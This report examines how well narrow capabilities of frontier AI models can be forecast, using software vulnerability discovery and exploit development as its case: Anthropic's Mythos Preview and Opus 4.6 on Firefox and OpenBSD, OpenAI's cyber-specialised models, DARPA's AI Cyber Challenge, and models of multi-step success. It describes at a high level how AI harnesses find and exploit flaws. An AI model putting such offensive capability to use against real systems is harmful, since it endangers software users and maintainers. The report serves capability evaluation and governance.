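# How well the capabilities of frontier AI models can be predicted in narrow domains, and what follows for governance

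## What it means to predict a capability in a narrow domain

Capability prediction means estimating what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do before anyone has seen it do it. Most of the interest is in frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Some of their properties are easy to forecast. For example, a developer can use a set of small models to estimate quite precisely how well a much larger one will predict text. It is much harder to forecast narrow capabilities, meaning the ability to do one specific kind of task, such as adding three-digit numbers or finding flaws in source code.

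This matters in practice because people who worry about AI mostly worry about specific things a model might do. A government that wants hospitals to secure their computers before models can break into them needs a date, or at least a range of dates, for that ability. Knowing that next year's model will be better on average doesn't help it much. In 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills, and commentators argued about how large the advance was and whether anyone should have been surprised.

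### How developers build a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages that overlap in practice. In the first, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside it) to reduce the error. The average error is called the training loss.

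Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. The developer may train the model further on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because a computer can often check the answer.

A finished model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a simple harness that Anthropic uses to look for software flaws. It gives the model an isolated computer containing a program and its source code, and a short request to find a security flaw. The model rates the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain one. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, run the program, test their suspicions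 and write a report, and a final copy checks whether the reported flaw is real and important. The same model would presumably find much less in a chat window where it couldn't run the program. Recent models also do better with more computing power during use, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so their effective abilities can grow after training.

A forecaster can predict a capability at several stages. Before training, the only evidence is earlier models, perhaps some small trial models, and the plan for the new model. Evidence is scarcest at this stage, but a forecast is most useful because the developer can still change the plan or start on safeguards.

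During training, the developer can test checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at particular moments, but the results can mislead. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on security tests, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, attributes part of the public disagreement about the model to confusion between these two versions.

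Between the end of training and the start of testing, the model has the capability, but nobody knows how strong it is. This interval matters more than it used to because a developer's staff may use a new model long before its public release. Anthropic introduced a testing window before deploying Mythos internally, according to the essay *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible if they’d developed Mythos*.

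After testing a model, a forecaster still has to predict from the results what will happen when many people use it. Tests can show that a model has a capability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* gives lying as an example. One lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. In an early case, OpenAI did not know everything GPT-3 could do when it released the model in 2020. Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report in which Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, recalled that the company discovered during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python code. OpenAI learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could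 also build websites in JavaScript.

### Loss, averages and single tasks

Whether a forecast succeeds depends largely on what it tries to predict. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made an early version of this point in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), where they argued that a large model's loss is highly predictable but its specific abilities are not.

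Loss follows what researchers call a scaling law. In its simplest form,

$$L = aC^{-b},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the computing power that goes into training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the developer fits to smaller models. Taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log a - b \log C$, a straight line, so a developer can extend the line to a model that does not exist yet. Each doubling of computing power multiplies the loss by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. The law holds only if the developer enlarges the model and its training data in step, and it must fail eventually, since no model can predict text perfectly. Within those limits Ganguli and colleagues report only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude.

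Average performance over many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) is a less specific target, and it tends to improve as loss falls. One widely used average is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that the index merges many benchmarks into one score and does not hit a ceiling the way individual benchmarks do.

Performance on a single task can change quite differently from the average across many tasks. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. If one task in an average of a hundred jumps from 1% to 80%, the average rises by only 0.79 percentage points, which is easy to miss.

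Their clearest example is very close to that. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (or weights) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion managed 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, managed 80%. The other two examples are weaker. Gopher, a DeepMind model, went from under 30% to 60% on a test where guessing yields 25%, but the sizes they quote, under 6 billion parameters and 280 billion, are so far apart that a steep, steady climb could have produced the same scores. The test also covers subjects from chemistry to law, so its score is itself something of an average. Google's code-writing models improved abruptly, though from a low base. They rose from 6% to 13% of solutions correct when their size doubled, after hardly improving over the previous hundredfold increase.

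The paper shows that jumps happen, but not how often. Ganguli and colleagues offered only an impression that jumps affect a minority of tasks and are not especially rare. Four years later, Bengio and colleagues still write that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear, and that they disagree about how unpredictable these jumps, known as emergence, are.

Nobody has a complete list of the tasks a model can do, and better curves would not solve that problem. To illustrate this, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked which would reoffend, a use they thought no one should make of such models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black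 defendants 2.21 times as often as for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model was a general text predictor, and anyone who had not thought to test it on this task would have missed both the ability and the bias.

The 2022 argument is out of date in one respect. Its main evidence plots performance against model size, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvement now comes increasingly from post-training and from computing power used when the model runs. A scaling law for pre-training loss does not account for either of these sources of improvement.

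### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could misuse. Vulnerability discovery means finding one, and exploit development means turning a known one into a working attack. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. Discovery here means finding the faulty line of code, while exploit development means working out which input will crash the program or make it run code of the attacker's choice.

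A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so they have had no time to fix it. An N-day is a known vulnerability whose fix many users have not yet installed. Zero-days are useful for testing models because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a problem that no one had found. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason they moved from older benchmarks to real, unexamined code.

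People often treat finding software flaws and exploiting them as a single "cyber capability", which makes forecasts less accurate. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that it had already reported to Mozilla, the browser's maker, and asked the model to exploit each one. In several hundred runs costing about $4,000, the model turned a flaw into a working exploit in two cases. InfoQ (2026) reported that both exploits worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such attacks. Finding the flaws had cost an order of magnitude less. The model's skill at finding bugs was therefore a poor guide to its skill at exploiting them. The gap between the two skills was also a poor guide to later models, since Mythos Preview had closed much of it by April.

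Attackers and defenders also need different skills. A defender can often repair a flaw without writing an exploit for it, while an attacker has to find the flaw and then exploit it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason why exploit development concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests. Epoch AI found that security benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, and that the best models already scored near the maximum on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The two skills overlap in one respect: a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, so a model that can write one raises fewer false alarms.

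Testers rely on two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which usually calls for one skill at a time. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model must carry out many steps in sequence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a 32-step range that runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them is decent evidence about attacks on small, poorly guarded networks but little evidence about attacks on well-guarded ones.

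### Whether, when, how strong and at what cost

"Models will be able to find zero-days" is a prediction of sorts, but it leaves out nearly everything that a person making plans would need. It gives no date. It also gives no measure of strength, and strength depends heavily on how testers count. If a model succeeds in a single attempt with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

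$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 5%, the chance of at least one success in twelve attempts is about 46%. This matters because developers and institutes score their tests differently. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports success within twelve attempts on its capture-the-flag tasks, whereas the AI Security Institute averages single attempts. Longer attempts also raise the chance of success. On the institute's range, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), the largest budget tested.

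Cost is the part that forecasts most often omit, and it is hard to determine even after the fact. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. Nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be, so the cost of the discovery is closer to the total, which also paid for several dozen lesser findings.

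### Surprise, and compared with what

A model can match one expectation of its capabilities and not another. The dispute over Mythos Preview mixes up at least three expectations: the developer's stated forecast, the extrapolated trend, and what the public or officials expected.

According to InfoQ, Anthropic judged in March 2026 that the gap between Claude's skill at finding flaws and its skill at exploiting them was unlikely to last. Given that statement, Mythos Preview was no surprise. But the statement included no date or number, so it could hardly have been proved wrong, and it does not show whether Anthropic expected so large a change within a month.

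A trend gives a firmer baseline if people agree on which trend to use. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend line for exploit development and could not tell how large the advance in discovery was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reproduces figures from Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which the company placed the model about 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was only about 1 point above. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a calculation by Ramez Naam in which the jump is much less striking once the line includes other companies' models. On Naam's reading, Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models and moved narrowly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the comparison means much. Naam and Greenblatt could accept the same score for Mythos Preview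 and still disagree about whether it was a surprise.

The public's expectations are the hardest of the three to determine. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that the advance had "arrived sooner than expected". One columnist's impression is weak evidence of what the public expected and no evidence of what officials expected, since they may have had better or worse information.

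Developers seldom publish forecasts for specific tasks, which limits what anyone can conclude about how well they forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that projections outside software engineering are scarce and that public knowledge of how companies build and evaluate their most advanced models is limited, partly because of trade secrets. Developers may have privately forecast their models' hacking skills well or poorly, but outsiders can't judge those forecasts unless developers write down the task, the harness, the budget and the date before the result comes in.

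## The record in software vulnerability discovery, 2024 to 2026

Few published forecasts are available to check, so outsiders mostly have to judge how predictable capabilities are from what models have achieved and when. Software security is a good domain for this because the people who maintain a program can usually confirm whether a reported flaw is real. None of the models worked entirely alone, since people chose the software, built the harness and usually checked the results, and they helped much more in some cases than in others.

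### From SQLite to the AI Cyber Challenge final

In August 2024 the US defence research agency DARPA held the semifinal of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs for the systems to find. Seven teams each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The system built by one of them, Team Atlanta, also found a flaw that nobody had planted in SQLite, a widely used database program.

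*Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, by a member of Team Atlanta, reports that the team's system ran without human intervention and that the team did not know SQLite would come up. The system still relied on the team's expertise, because its members had written their own habits as code auditors into the prompts and connected the language models to conventional program analysis tools. The flaw it found in SQLite was a missing check that could crash the program, and the writer admits that human researchers might call it trivial. The flaw was real but earned no points, since the contest counted only planted flaws. A message published by Openwall (2024) confirms that SQLite's developers fixed it.

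The find prompted Google to try its own agent on SQLite. The agent, Big Sleep, was a joint project of Google's Project Zero security team and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. In October 2024 it found a more serious flaw, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024) believed the discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown and exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

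The team had narrowed the search considerably for its agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It collected recent changes to SQLite's code, discarded the trivial ones and asked the agent whether each remaining change pointed to a related problem elsewhere. It chose this approach because it thought the models of the time were better at looking for variants of a known problem than at open-ended research. Fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, had missed this flaw. The team ran a fuzzer for another 150 processor-hours and still didn't find it. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer built for a particular program would probably find at least as many flaws as its agent.

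In July 2025 The Hacker News reported another SQLite flaw found by Google's Big Sleep agent. Google said the agent had identified the flaw before attackers could use it. The following month, Google announced the agent's first 20 reported vulnerabilities.

In June 2025, academic researchers published CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software. The model gets a description of a flaw and must produce an input that triggers it. The models' inputs also exposed 15 zero-days in current software, although the benchmark was not designed to look for them.

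The final of DARPA's contest took place that August. Seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68%). Some accounts give 77% and 61%, which are based on an earlier, mistaken count of 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted.

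The systems had found only 37% of the planted flaws at the semifinal, but *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the difference between the two scores reflects a year's progress in AI. The researchers examined the finalists' code and the competition's records. They also ran plain fuzzing in the laboratory with similar resources, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The organisers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find so that they could test repair. Some teams scored far better than others mainly because their software kept running.

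Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this to the language-model components. But the 86% is the combined score of seven elaborate systems that experts had built for the purpose, so it is weak evidence of what one general-purpose model could have done at the time.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Firefox

By early 2026 a general-purpose model could find serious flaws in a web browser with much less machinery around it. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, describe how Anthropic got there. In late 2025 the company's staff judged Claude Opus 4.5 close to solving all of CyberGym and wanted a harder test. (Anthropic later reported only 67% for the newer Opus 4.6. The scoring rule probably explains the difference, since Epoch AI notes that the best models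 crash the target in over 95% of tasks if any flaw counts, and not just the one in the description.)

Researchers first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. It reproduced a high percentage, which surprised them, but they couldn't rule out that some of those flaws were in its training data, so they moved to the current version of the browser. The model reported a real flaw after twenty minutes. Three researchers checked it before filing a report, and by then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then encouraged them to submit all their findings in bulk.

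In two weeks the model went through nearly 6,000 source files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. These yielded 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity flaws as it fixed in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues describe all 112 reports as true positives, but this seems to mean only that the underlying bugs were real. About one report in five led to a recognised vulnerability.

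Anthropic's researchers chose the target and the part of it to start with, the model searched for flaws, and Mozilla's engineers decided which crashes mattered for security. Since Big Sleep's first success sixteen months earlier, human help had shifted from telling the model where a flaw might be to sorting through its findings.

### Claude Mythos Preview on the same flaws

Ben Asher and colleagues remarked that Opus 4.6 was weak at exploitation, and they expected the gap to close. Their remark made no claim about the next model, though it could look like a failed forecast when Mythos Preview appeared a month later.

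The gap closed quickly. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. Anthropic gives the conditions in its system card, the document a developer publishes about the tests of a new model.

The test starts from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The model gets five trials for each, 250 in all, and succeeds if it copies a secret file, which requires running code of its own choosing. The test environment contains Firefox's JavaScript engine but not the browser's sandbox or its other outer defences. If the 181 successes come from these 250 trials, as seems likely, the success rate was 72%. Opus 4.6's success rate in its original run was about 1% or less.

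The two runs are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic designed the formal test after the first run. In the first run, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to exploit each of the flaws it had reported. In the formal test, each trial starts from one category, but the model must also look through all the crashes and pick the most promising. A model that can choose will tend to keep returning to the easiest flaws. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, so its 181 successful attempts produced far fewer distinct exploits.

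Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the formal test, and Mythos Preview again did far better. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. That gap is much smaller than 181 against two, and the main change was in how often an attempt worked.

Anthropic repeated the test without the two easiest flaws, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better than before. After reading a few transcripts, the testers suspected that Sonnet had recognised those two flaws as the best candidates and wasted its effort on them, because it wasn't capable enough to succeed with either. Once they were removed, it explored others and had more success. A model's score on a task like this therefore depends partly on which other flaws the testers leave in.

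The Firefox test alone does not show that Mythos Preview could attack a normal user's browser. Carlini and colleagues mention one case in which the model got past a browser's sandbox, but they withhold the details. According to the system card, however, outside testers gave an early version of the model a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and it found no new way out.

Several other tests compare the same two models. In one, Anthropic runs a model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs from the OSS-Fuzz collection and grades the worst crash on a five-level scale. In the academic benchmarks ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model receives a known flaw and has to exploit it.

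| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (Anthropic) | Setting off a known flaw from a description | 67% | 83% |
| OSS-Fuzz programs, two lowest levels (Carlini and colleagues) | A crash of limited severity | roughly 250–275 | 595 |
| OSS-Fuzz programs, top level (Carlini and colleagues) | Full control of what the program does next | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym (Cheng and colleagues) | Exploiting the given flaw within two hours | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
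| ExploitBench (Cheng and colleagues) | Running one's own code in the JavaScript engine that Chrome uses | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |

The improvement is small on tests that require only a crash and very large on tests that require a complete exploit. Part of this difference arises because Opus 4.6 already did well on CyberGym, which left less room for improvement. On ExploitGym the number of successes rose about tenfold, far less than in the Firefox comparison, so the Firefox ratio is not a good measure of the overall advance. Anthropic ran the Claude trials on both academic benchmarks itself, but it gave its ExploitBench transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified the results.

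Mythos Preview also reduced how much a user needs to know about security to produce an exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way into a program and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These results don't establish whether the model was ahead of the existing trend.

### Skills that Anthropic says it did not train

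Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that whatever makes a model better at repairing a flaw also makes it better at exploiting one. This is plausible, because both tasks require working out exactly why a program goes wrong, and a model does better at both if it can keep testing its guesses for hours.

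If they are right, a developer can't tell from its training plan everything the next model will be able to do. It has to think of abilities it never aimed for and test for them. Thinking of hacking was easy for Anthropic, because it had tracked its models' hacking skills for some time. A developer with no security team might have trained a similar model and learned from customers how good it was at exploiting vulnerabilities.

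Outsiders cannot check the claim, however, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out training that builds the same skills indirectly. A model that learns to program sees many bugs, and reinforcement learning on debugging may teach habits that are just as useful for attacking software. Anthropic attributes the model's general improvement to particular advances by its human researchers, but it considers the details too sensitive to publish. Settling the question would require training two versions of the same model, one without any security-related material, and comparing them.

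### How much better the model is at discovery

Most of this evidence concerns exploitation. It is harder to say whether Mythos Preview is also much better at finding flaws.

The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed. FFmpeg is a video library so widely used that researchers have written papers on how to fuzz software of its kind. Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws without human intervention after the first request. They also acknowledge that the FFmpeg flaw is not critical and would be hard to exploit.

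Anthropic's largest claim is that it has found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published, so it could describe very few of them. For some of the others, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its documents, which will let readers confirm later that it had those documents in April. Outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic extrapolates from this to over a thousand critical flaws, which is valid only if the 198 reports were typical. They may not have been, because the company sends the findings that look most severe to human reviewers first.

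Mozilla's figures are public. Expert Insights' *Claude's Mythos Model Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 after searching the code with an early version of Mythos Preview, more than twelve times the 22 from Opus 4.6. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that his team had found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and the model can't. That puts the model level with good human researchers, who are few and expensive. The figures don't show that Opus 4.6 would have missed the 271 flaws, because Mozilla and Anthropic had practised on the same browser by the time of the second search, and the two searches may have differed a lot in size.

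The broadest evidence has the same problem. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 organisations that had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The count will probably rise further, because flaws take time to reach the public records.

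But the organisations also began to search much harder. Anthropic put up to $100 million of free model use into the programme, and OpenAI started a programme of its own. As a rough model, the number of flaws found is

$$N = S \times y,$$

where $S$ is the amount of searching and $y$ the number of flaws that each unit of searching turns up. May's figure is 3.62 times the baseline. A better model could produce that by raising $y$, but so could an old model with 3.62 times as much searching, or rather more than that, because the easiest flaws run out. Without knowing how much the organisations searched before and after April, nobody can divide the increase between the two.

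The experience of curl's maintainers suggests that $y$ may not have changed very much. Curl is a code library for transferring data, and few programs have had as many security audits. Several AI tools had already scanned it before Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier AI tools were already very good. That is fair, but this case isn't a good measure of how much better Mythos Preview is, because even a much better tool would find few extra flaws in a program that has almost none left.

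AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. If so, the knowledge needed to understand those flaws was available well before April. But recognising a flaw is much easier than finding it, at least when someone has already picked out the right piece of code. In a real search, the model has to go through thousands of files and dismiss all the harmless code that looks suspicious. A small model that saw flaws everywhere would also recognise the ones Anthropic showcased, so AISLE's result would be more informative alongside the number of false alarms that the same models raise on sound code.

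The OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a fair comparison of discovery, because each model gets one run per entry point. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes at the two lowest levels as Opus 4.6, if those levels don't overlap. This result calls for caution because Anthropic's test is private, a crash is not always a vulnerability, and giving each model one run doesn't guarantee equal spending. Still, a factor of about two fits the other evidence better than a factor of twelve.

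Mythos Preview may also have brought an important gain in the work that follows discovery. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. The curl result looks like an exception, with four false alarms to one real flaw, but even curl's maintainers remarked that there weren't many false alarms. Engineers' time is the scarce resource for Mozilla or Cloudflare, so a model that wastes less of it can have a large practical effect even if it finds no more flaws per dollar.

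### OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has since taken a different approach, releasing versions with extra training for security work alongside its general models and limiting them to approved users. These versions can show how deliberate training affects the same skills.

OpenAI released the full version of one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 22 June 2026. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* relays OpenAI's scores. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, against 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5. The gain was again larger in exploitation, with 39.5% against 25.95% on ExploitGym.

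GPT-5.5's ExploitGym score is higher than the 157 out of 898 (17.5%) reported for Mythos Preview, but the two scores are comparable only if OpenAI used the same time limit and counting rule as Cheng and colleagues. Cheng and colleagues stopped every trial after two hours, and the 157 includes only trials in which Mythos Preview used the intended flaw. Including trials in which it got in through a different flaw raises its score to 226 (25.2%). Epoch AI compared the two models across about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview well ahead in exploit development.

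OpenAI's models have also found many real flaws. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company found and patched critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems such as FreeBSD and Linux. A secondhand list from Anti-Abuse includes 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser and a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Anthropic had already run Mythos Preview on OpenBSD a thousand times, so either that search missed the OpenBSD flaw or the flaw was among the dozens that Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

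People are still heavily involved in this work. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which engineers review the models' findings before they reach the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom already have more reports than they can handle.

The next special version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, improved at some security skills but, less expectedly, did worse at a closely related one. OpenAI introduced it on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI trained it for exploit development and advanced security research, and it beat both GPT-5.5-Cyber and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. It also got better at finding zero-days and judging their severity. But it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when it had to explore a whole codebase, find a flaw, prove it and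 write a good report.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model from September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from OpenAI's table of results, as reproduced by the security vendor Penligent. If OpenAI measured all its models in the same way, Astra is only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specially trained model from June. Special training had apparently brought GPT-5.5-Cyber close to a level that OpenAI's general models reached about three months later.

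Astra scored 85.4% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws, compared with 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was larger on ExploitBench, where Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. However, all the ExploitBench flaws are public, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of them in training. Its researchers therefore built a new test set from 20 serious flaws in the JavaScript engine that ExploitBench covers, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%.

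Both models did far worse on the new flaws, perhaps because they were familiar with the old ones or because the new ones are harder. Either way, Astra's perfect score on the public set overstates how well it handles flaws it has never seen. Memorisation cannot explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws, where it scored more than three times as high, although the exact ratio is uncertain with only 20 flaws.

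## How steady improvement can produce a sudden change on one task

Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores rose modestly on tests that only required causing a crash, but enormously on tests that required a complete exploit. Steady improvement at everything can produce this pattern. An exploit takes many steps and one mistake can ruin it, so gains on each step multiply.

### Tasks with many steps

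Suppose a task has $n$ steps and a model gets each step right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the model completes it with probability

$$P = p^n.$$

On a task of 20 steps, a model that completes each step with probability $p = 0.80$ succeeds about 1% of the time. At 0.90 it succeeds about 12% of the time, at 0.95 about 36% and at 0.98 about 67%. While $p$ rose from 0.50 to 0.80, the success rate on the whole task never got much above 1%, so only someone who scored the individual steps would have seen steady progress.

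Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round and ask how many steps a task can have before the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With a per-step success rate of $p = 0.90$, a model has about a 50% chance of completing a task of six or seven steps. At 0.99, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 0.999 on one of about 693. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would raise its score on a benchmark of single steps by less than one percentage point.

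Researchers tested models on a deliberately simple task. The model gets a list of words, each with a number attached, and has to add up the numbers for the words it is asked about. The longest sum that each model got right at least 80% of the time in a single response was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, the three models made an error on roughly 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.19% of steps. Differences this small would be very hard to detect with a few hundred single-step questions.

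The formula explains how a jump can happen, but forecasting one is still hard. If a forecaster knows only that the next model's $p$ will lie between 0.93 and 0.97, the predicted success rate on 20 steps ranges from 23% to 54%. For most real tasks, nobody knows $p$ or $n$ in advance.

The formula is also too easy to fit after the fact. The rise from roughly 1% to roughly 72% in Anthropic's Firefox comparison would mean that $p$ went from 0.79 to 0.98 if an exploit takes 20 steps, or from 0.955 to 0.997 if it takes 100. Both versions fit perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula describes what happened. In both versions, the error rate per step also falls by more than a factor of ten, so although compounding can make progress look more abrupt than it was, a jump of that size still requires a lot of progress.

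### Repeated attempts

An attacker or a tester can usually try more than once, which raises the chance of success from $q$ in one attempt to $1-(1-q)^k$ in $k$ independent attempts. The model with $p = 0.80$ has a 1.15% chance of completing the 20-step task in one attempt and about a 69% chance of completing it at least once in 100 attempts.

Retries help only if someone can tell which attempt worked. An exploit is easy to check because the program either runs the attacker's code or it doesn't. A business plan or a medical diagnosis is harder to check, so a hundred attempts may produce many plausible answers without showing which one is right.

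Allowing retries also makes the sudden rise happen earlier. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success on the same task is about 8% at $p = 0.70$, 69% at 0.80 and 98% at 0.85. The model with $p = 0.85$ succeeds only 4% of the time in a single attempt. Two testers who allowed different numbers of attempts could therefore disagree by a whole generation of models about when models gained the ability.

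The $q$ in the formula has to be the chance of success on the particular task, not an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others. Its average success rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts a 99% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, but the true chance is zero for 19 out of 20 tasks.

Real data look somewhat like this. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, ran models repeatedly on its software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses the sets of runs by one model on one task. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long a human needs for the task, about 60% of the sets should have been all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Apparently, there are many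 tasks that a given model either nearly always or almost never solves, and extra attempts add little on either kind.

### Recovery, weak links and accumulating errors

Real tasks break the assumptions behind $p^n$, sometimes in ways that make success likelier and sometimes in ways that make it less likely.

Models can recover from mistakes, which raises their effective accuracy per step from $p$ to $p + (1-p)r$, where $r$ is the share of errors they notice and repair. If a model is right 90% of the time and repairs half its errors, its effective accuracy is 95%, and its success rate on a 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the success rate is 67%. A developer could cause a jump in the success rate by training a model to check its own work, without making its first tries more accurate. Exploit development is a promising field for such training, because the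 model can run the program and see whether its guess was right.

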